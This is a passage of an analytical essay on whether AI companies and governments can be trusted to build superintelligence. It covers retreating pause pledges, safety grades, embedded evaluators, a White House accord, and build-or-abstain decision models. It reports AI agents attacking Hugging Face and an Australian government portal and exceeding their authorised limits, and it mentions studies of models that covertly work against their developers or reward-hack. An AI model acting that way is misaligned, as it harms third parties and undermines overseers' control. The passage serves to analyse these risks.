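OpenAI's structure also changed. It began as a non-profit and later took money from investors, but capped their returns. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the cap removed the temptation to pursue unlimited profit at the risk of releasing something catastrophically dangerous, and presented the charter pledge as another way to give the company good incentives. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI has since restructured into a for-profit company and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution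 of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates the main cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

The change to the mission statement is weak evidence by itself, because a company can delete a word without changing its engineering. The changes to OpenAI's pledge and its unusual structure matter more, because the company had offered both as reasons to trust its incentives.

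In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if the safeguards it thought it needed for more capable models weren't ready. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

The justification is Ruth's argument that stopping alone gives the lead to a careless rival. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends a broader version of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

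This reasoning is coherent, but a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and close competition creates that disadvantage. If a company with close rivals is free to carry on, the promise no longer applies in the situation people were most worried about.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

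### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI has also stopped work when stopping was expensive. On 18 August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after further incidents with its agents, it paused other training of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

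Each of these decisions meant that expensive computers or a finished product earned less than they could have. The two pauses came after agents had misbehaved, so they show that OpenAI will give up income once something has gone wrong. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted before customers had the model.

Anthropic's main example is Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The blog techtrenches.dev, which is hostile to Anthropic, quotes this and points out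 that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it.

That break-in shows poor security, but it doesn't make the restriction a sham. Anyone who wanted to buy Mythos in April could confirm that Anthropic wouldn't sell it. How much Anthropic gave up is much harder to check. Its partners may have paid well for their access, and Anthropic could still use the model itself. Only Anthropic knows how large its lead was, just as only Anthropic knew the original start date when it said in November that it had postponed a training run.

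The record shows that companies have sometimes given something up for safety. It is weaker evidence that they would do so whenever safety required it. Each company made these decisions itself and could have reversed them at any time.

### Bad news and who hears it

People outside a company can protect themselves from its mistakes only if someone tells them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attack on Hugging Face set off a series of admissions about similar incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. The site was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The developer learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later.

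A developer may need some of those forty days to find out what its agents did. But whoever runs a breached website needs to know early, even if the first report is incomplete, so they can close the hole and look for damage. The delay would be unremarkable at an ordinary software company, but it is more worrying here because a more capable agent could do far more in that time.

In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are one side's claims, and Bonta uses "loss of control" to mean something milder than the permanent loss Yudkowsky fears. But if the number is roughly right, the public had heard about only a small fraction of the incidents before the lawsuit.

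A company's employees are often the first to know about a problem, and OpenAI's treatment of three employees is in dispute. It fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times article carrying the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI's security officers examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear.

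The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the group OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

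Neither side has published enough for outsiders to tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs secret, partly because a thief could use them. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an outside investigator may well say less to the next investigator, even if OpenAI's account is true.

### Nine companies on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic comparison of the builders. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven experts then gave each company an American school grade in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

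| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D |
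| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The industry performs worst on existential safety, which includes companies' plans for keeping highly advanced AI under control. Even the three leading companies are much better at explaining what they do than at showing that it would be enough. The reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and doubted its reliance on detecting bad behaviour, because detecting it does not prevent it.

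The institute's advice to each company is more useful than the letters. It wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the company enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of it. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

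None of the three Chinese developers had published a full safety framework. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. It does credit Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers, and Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' misalignment. Regulation can't fully explain the ratings, because DeepSeek works under the same government and still failed. Poor safety practice isn't limited to Chinese developers either, since xAI and Mistral also failed.

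eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. They have other limits as well:

- The evidence ends before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's pauses and the arrival of outside evaluators.
- Small differences can change a letter. On the American scale a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so OpenAI missed the first by 0.02 and Anthropic the second by 0.04. One slightly kinder reviewer could have changed either grade.
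- The panel leans towards concern. David Krueger, one of its members, calls the companies' lack of progress "scandalous", and another member runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.
- The reviewers saw mostly what companies choose to publish. A company with good habits and few documents would do badly, while one with excellent documents that its engineers ignore might do well.

The panel's leaning could lower every company's grade, but it does less to explain why Anthropic scored eight times as much as Mistral, so the ranking is more reliable than the letter grades. The last problem is more serious, because the Future of Life Institute's own reviewers concluded that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' conduct. Measuring that gap requires someone to look inside the companies.

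### Letting outsiders in

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company with access to much of what its staff can see. Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release and reported how it behaved. An embedded evaluator can also examine how the training went and ask the engineers why they made particular decisions.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to the safety of its models, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It can instead show the material to independent experts, who publish their conclusions. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

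Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, internal access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

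Anthropic gives METR its highest tier of access and other evaluators less. Those on the lowest tier study a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is on this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators on a middle tier have more access and can publish without permission.

Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, is a less reassuring choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, because an evaluator who might lose a large customer has a reason to write a mild report,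 even if nobody asks for one.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must approve in advance which employees they may talk to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
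| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The organisations are well placed to study these questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a check on whether OpenAI's tests would catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If the tests are poor, a model could score well on them and still behave in these ways.

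But the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that unplanned conversations matter because employees tell an investigator what she has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

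Even if an employee talks to Apollo, the public may not learn what they said. If an engineer told Apollo that a worrying result never reached the safety team, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. It is a valuable safeguard because readers can at least learn where the gaps are.

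The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but raises the more basic objection that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and keeps its commitments. Assessing how a model behaves is no substitute for this, because a company could pass the assessment while its executives overruled the safety staff on the next release.

Amodei would probably say this episode partly supports his idea of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to match it. Altman's promise followed Anthropic's, and OpenAI signed agreements within about two months. But a rival can match the announcement more easily than the practice, and it took specialists to notice the difference.

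### What outsiders still cannot check

Model architecture, the basic design of a model, is the most important thing that evaluators may not see at Anthropic. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired had warned colleagues that new architectures might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Investigators understood the July attack largely by reading what the agents had written. If a new architecture replaced that text with something nobody could read, an evaluator without access to the design might learn of the change only when the usual methods stopped working.

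Companies have a good reason to keep their architectures secret, because the designs are valuable and easy to leak. Evaluators can also learn a great deal by testing how well a model's written reasoning predicts its behaviour. But these tests reveal a loss of transparency only after the company has built the model, when it has spent the money and will be reluctant to start again.

The public sees less of the evidence than outside reviewers do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR saw some of that evidence. For a later study, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and techtrenches.dev reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.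 Readers can trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the conclusion themselves.

Evaluators also have trouble knowing whether they have seen everything. They can inspect the records a company gives them, but they can report that others are missing only if they know those records exist. The companies choose their evaluators and agree the scope with them beforehand, so an embarrassing subject may never come up. All of this applies only to companies that have let evaluators in.

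### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement meant to spread such checks across the industry. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

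Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. They must also keep the models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
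4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

The design is sensible because each layer can catch failures in the one before. Executives would find it harder to withhold information from a board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor. Honest compliance would change xAI considerably, since the safety index found almost nothing of the kind there.

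But the accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree on its own tests. The accord also sets no penalty for failing and doesn't require companies to publish the results.

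The accord may still prove useful. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four evaluators, and a company is easier to embarrass over a commitment it has signed publicly. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Until that happens, the companies can abandon the accord when competition makes it inconvenient, as they did with their pledges to pause.

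### Are governments more trustworthy?

The safety index does not grade governments, and no government has built a model that competes with the leading companies' best, so the evidence about governments as builders is indirect. But governments have begun to acquire a record as overseers.

The US government's record of reviewing powerful models is short and uneven. Trump abolished his predecessor's safety review soon after he took office, then signed an order in June 2026 that created a very similar one. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. The signed version gave it 30, after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI. METR's study inside Anthropic lasted 78 days. The two tasks are different, but a government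 that wanted to do more than run standard tests would find 30 days tight.

Companies also try to shape the laws that would govern them. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to members of Congress. As techtrenches.dev describes it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on matters such as reporting incidents, and critics said the overridden rules would include parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed in 2025. Two days after the full text came out, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state rules. Lobbying is normal, and companies may know things that legislators need to hear, but a government that depends on the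 industry for expertise may end up with rules that suit the industry.

Governments are also customers of AI companies. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. The reviewers for the safety index singled out Anthropic's military work for criticism, citing a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic does set limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A ministry that wants the most capable AI for its armed forces has a reason to be lenient with the company that supplies it. If the ministry built the AI itself, the same people would build, use and inspect it.

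Unlike METR, a government can compel a company to provide evidence. METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In its lawsuit, California can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and to make its executives answer questions under oath.

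## What should one do when feasibility and trust are both uncertain?

Companies and governments have to decide whether to build a superintelligence before anyone knows whether it would obey its builder or which builder would use it well. If they abstain, someone worse may build it instead. A simple calculation shows how these two doubts combine and which matters more in a given situation.

### Build or abstain

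The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A builder either builds now or abstains. If it abstains, a rival may build instead, or the world may wait. Loss of control counts as 0, and an obedient AI used for everyone counts as 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that the system does what its builder intends | 0.7 for this builder, 0.5 for the rival |
| t | Chance that the builder uses the system for everyone | 0.8 for this builder, 0.4 for the rival |
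| c | Value of a power grab | 0.2 |
| w | Value of a world that waits | 0.8 |
| r | Chance that the rival builds if this builder abstains | 0.9 or 0.3 |

The two choices are then worth:

building = a(t + (1 − t)c)

abstaining = r × (value of the rival building) + (1 − r)w

In the first formula, the system obeys with probability a. If it does, the builder either uses it for everyone, which is worth 1, or grabs power, which is worth c. With the numbers in the table, building is worth 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.588. The same calculation for the rival gives 0.26.

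If the rival is 90% likely to step in, abstaining is worth 0.9 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.314, so this builder should go ahead. If the rival is only 30% likely to step in, abstaining is worth 0.638, and the builder should hold back. The choice flips when r, the probability that the rival steps in, is near 0.39. The builder is equally competent and trustworthy in both cases, and only the value of r differs.

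Ruth's argument for hurrying depends on r being high, and Omar's argument for a ban depends on governments being able to lower it. They could therefore give the laboratory opposite advice even if they agreed on every other number in the table.

### If alignment will probably fail

Suppose alignment is much harder than the table assumes, so that a is 0.2 for both builders. Building is then worth 0.168, while abstaining is worth 0.174 even when the rival is 90% likely to build. The better builder should therefore abstain even in the situation that seemed to favour it most.

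When both builders have the same chance a of aligning the system, replacing the rival with the better builder gains a × 0.32. That is 0.224 if a is 0.7, but only 0.064 if a is 0.2 and 0.006 if a is 0.02. If alignment is unlikely to work, it matters little who builds the system, because it will probably escape its builder's control either way.

A builder certain that its rival would go ahead could still do slightly better by building first. But when a is 0.2, lowering the rival's chance of building from 100% to 90% gains about 0.070, more than the 0.064 gained by taking the rival's place. In the original example, the same reduction gains 0.054 and taking the rival's place gains 0.328. Someone pessimistic about alignment therefore has good reason to work on restraining everyone, while an optimist has more reason to care about who wins.

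Some people would object that extinction is far worse than a zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on races in which a disaster would hit winners and losers alike, argues that the size of the disaster cancels out of each player's decision because it appears in everyone's payoffs. In the model here, that happens only if the rival is certain to build and both builders are equally likely to lose control. Otherwise the size of the disaster matters, and it can favor either building or abstaining. If loss of control counts as −1, the original builder has a stronger case for going ahead at r = 0.9, because it is more competent than its rival. In the pessimistic example, the near-tie becomes a clear case for abstaining, which scores −0.55 against −0.63 for building.

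### What racing does to the numbers

The model's most serious omission is that racing itself lowers a. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, a trade-off that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already included in a race model. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first but leaves less for safety. In some markets, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

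Suppose that hurrying cuts the better builder's a from 0.7 to 0.4. Building is then worth 0.336, barely more than the 0.314 from abstaining at r = 0.9. Suppose also that the rival would take more care if nobody were racing against it, raising its a from 0.5 to 0.6. Abstaining would then be worth 0.361, so the better builder should hold back even though the rival will almost certainly go ahead. A builder that bases its estimate of a on work done without time pressure will overestimate its chances in a race.

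The model also assumes that a builder who goes ahead will finish first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. The formula has no term for war. It also treats r as independent of what the builder does, but a rival that sees the builder racing may decide that it has to race too.

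Finally, nobody knows *a* to one decimal place. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes how some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, because the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers later made this kind of mistake when they treated lithium-7 as almost inert, and a hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the calculated force.

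The risk from a possible error in a risk calculation can easily outweigh the calculated risk. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation rests on a mistake, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, that possibility alone adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, more than 300 times Compton's limit. A company that reports a very low risk from its next model has to show both that the model passed its tests and that the tests measure the right thing.

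### The most optimistic builder decides

So far we have assumed that a single builder makes the choice. When several builders can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this causes problems even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

Suppose that launching a system would be a mistake, and that each builder has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If N builders judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

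1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of five builders has a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 20 builders it is 88%. This can happen even if no builder is biased or selfish and the group's average judgement is excellent, because any one builder can go ahead alone.

Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported about two dozen European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits before him. He reportedly thought a few would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

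Builders could reduce the danger by voting. If the five agreed to launch only with a majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake for a wrong launch to happen, and the chance of that is under 1%. But this figure depends even more than the 41% does on the builders making their mistakes independently, and AI companies read the same research and use similar tests. If a flaw in a shared test misled all five together, the chance of a wrong launch would be 10% with or without a vote.

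A vote among those able to carry out an initiative leaves out many of the doubters because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, people who thought it was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. This applies strongly to AI, since few people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build have founded companies to build it. A vote among five such companies would be better than letting each decide alone, but the voters would still be people already inclined to build it.

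A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that sensible people would allow for the unilateralist's curse. A builder's choice makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead, so the builder should consider what the others' restraint implies. If five builders are each right 75% of the time, the odds beforehand that a launch would be good are even, and only one builder judges it good, then the chance that it is good is about 4%. That builder, on learning the others' judgments, should therefore hold back despite its own opinion.

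The reasoning then becomes circular, because if everyone holds back for this reason, their restraint no longer reveals what they think. The post's solution is for each optimist to act only with some probability, which is about 15% for 15 equally accurate actors. The mathematics is sound, but it describes an AI race poorly. A company whose rivals haven't launched can't tell whether they think launching is unsafe or are merely behind. The argument also works only if builders don't mind which of them acts, and companies in a race mind very much.

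In Polborn's model of competition, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology, and the loosest restrictions determine the risk for all. A player that restricts its technology more tightly than even one rival lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk. All players therefore choose the same level of restriction, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are stable.

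More competitors can make this particular problem less severe. The gain from slightly looser restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, because one player's advantage matters less when there are more players. When players value winning little compared with survival, the danger is greatest with two rivals. So merging many laboratories into two might reduce the risk of an honest mistake but increase the temptation to loosen restrictions.

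### Has acting alone usually turned out badly?

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that much of what people now count as progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought that this would do harm. If he had deferred to his colleagues, the public would have stayed uninformed.

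The usual reply is that people remember the dissenters who were right. For superintelligence, a better reply is that the record covers only mistakes that left people able to recover. Australia, for example, is still dealing with the rabbits introduced there, but its people survived and can keep working on the problem.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks caution matters most where there are no later safeguards to catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer flags possible side effects, because many later stages exist to catch them. Societies have built similar safeguards around most activities where people act on their own optimism. Armstrong names small risks of enormous harm, weakly regulated fields and new technologies as cases where safeguards are missing, and gives future AI as an example of all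 three. Governments have added some checks since he wrote, though in the United States the main ones are a 30-day review and a voluntary accord.

The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If five parties must all agree to a project that would be good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is again a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Giving everyone a veto over superintelligence would guard against reckless launches but would also lead to some wrongful refusals. This trade-off is good if a wrongful refusal only causes delay, and worse if people are dying of something the AI could have cured.

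### Builders who rate themselves

The decision model requires a builder to estimate its own t, though few people are in a worse position to do so. Suppose two companies each put themselves in the table's first position (a = 0.7, t = 0.8) and the other in the second (a = 0.5, t = 0.4). At r = 0.9, both conclude that they should build, but they cannot both be right.

If the truth lies in the middle, both builders have a = 0.6 and t = 0.6, and building is worth 0.408 whoever does it, while abstaining is worth 0.447. When two builders are equally good and waiting is better than building, abstaining is the better choice for any r below 1, because the worst that can happen is that the other builder goes ahead. The whole argument for racing depends on being better than the rival, and a company is least impartial when judging this.

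Even slightly overestimating its own t can lead the original builder to the wrong choice. At r = 0.5, it should build if its t is 0.8 but abstain if it is 0.69. At r = 0.9, it should build as long as its t is above about 0.31, which leaves far more room for error. Overestimating t therefore does the most damage when it is uncertain whether a rival would step in.

Builders are likely to rate themselves highly, because people join a company partly out of trust in it and may leave if they lose that trust. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic that September, as writing of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". One resignation is weak evidence about either company, but it removes a sceptic from the next internal discussion, although Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,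 supported Coxon publicly and stayed.

Internal review doesn't solve this. Armstrong describes how scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous as part of their research answered critics with internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general appeals to the value of knowledge. He doesn't accuse them of dishonesty. It is natural to defend one's own field, and such reviews and appeals work well enough for ordinary research, but they weren't designed to deal with a small chance of a pandemic.

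The physicist Joseph Rotblat made this kind of mistake with good intentions. Bostrom and his co-authors recount that he realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, but at first told nobody. When war came, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped to start the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the model's terms, he set both r and his own side's t too high, and both errors favoured building.

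A builder can correct for some of this by using an outsider's estimate of its t, or by asking whether it would accept its own argument if a rival made it. Dario Amodei's argument about authoritarian states may well pass this test, since outsiders can compare how governments treat their critics. It gives much less support to a company that wants to beat another when both are in democracies.

### Waiting to learn

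A builder may do better to wait even if it has estimated its chances correctly. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 20, and nobody can undo the result. Starting now is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the builder first spends a year finding out which outcome to expect, which reduces its payoff by 1, it will go ahead only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 8 − 1 = 7 on average. The extra 3 is the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

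This result depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the builder could stop a bad project after losing only 1, starting now would be worth 7.8, and the builder should start. The builder should also start now if the year of study revealed nothing, because waiting would then be worth 3.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to an economy whose industries can switch one by one to a new technology that makes output grow faster. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back. An industry should adopt when:

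extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the industry is trapped)

Here μ is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, because a disaster that was coming might already have happened. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

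The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster later. In the example, adoption takes about 40 years to reach every industry if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly because, in the example, the damage grows with the technology's power. With a high growth rate, a delay also sacrifices little compared with the gains still to come. This result holds only when the potential damage is large.

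In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds instead that in many scenarios making firms liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability is attractive when the harm is limited and the firm can pay, but it cannot address a permanent loss of control, because there may be no court left to enforce it.

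Superintelligence differs from the technology in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, mostly in ways that strengthen the case for caution. In their model, the damage is worth one to five times an industry's output, and a country can adopt the technology one industry at a time. The first system able to overpower humanity could put everything at risk at once. But a difference in how people learn weakens the case for caution.

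### When waiting teaches nothing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave learning from early use to later work. Their assumption is reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks. For loss of control, however, a decade without disaster in which nobody built a superintelligence would be no evidence that the first one would be friendly.

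Time alone therefore isn't enough, and what matters is what people do with it. Waiting is worth little in several situations:

- Nobody does the research, or the research improves capability and leaves alignment where it was.
- The missing evidence can come only from the dangerous system itself. If good behaviour in weaker models reveals nothing about stronger ones, more tests on weaker models won't help.
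- No result would change the decision, because the builder means to launch whatever the tests show.

The second possibility is the most troubling, and the evidence on it is mixed. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a few more years would bring better methods for measurable faults, but Irving's phase shift is a reason to doubt they would be enough. People could also use the time to find ways of detecting bad goals directly, build institutions that raise t, or agree on checks that lower r. They can learn about all of these without launching anything.

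In the decision model, w depends on the answer to this question. A value of 0.8 makes sense if waiting eventually leads to a much safer system, or if a world without superintelligence is good enough as it is. If people instead wait, learn nothing, and then let the same builder try with the same chances, w is only 0.588. It is lower still if people suffer avoidable harm in the meantime, which Bostrom includes in his model of when to launch. With w at 0.588, the value of abstaining at r = 0.3 falls from 0.638 to 0.49, and building at once is the better choice for any r above zero.

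Those who could impose a delay may also wait too long to prepare for it. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and lose the ability to act if they wait. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, whatever one thinks of the technology. Inspectors and legal powers take years to put in place, and a government without either when a warning arrives will be unable to stop development.

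## Is building it first ever the safer choice?

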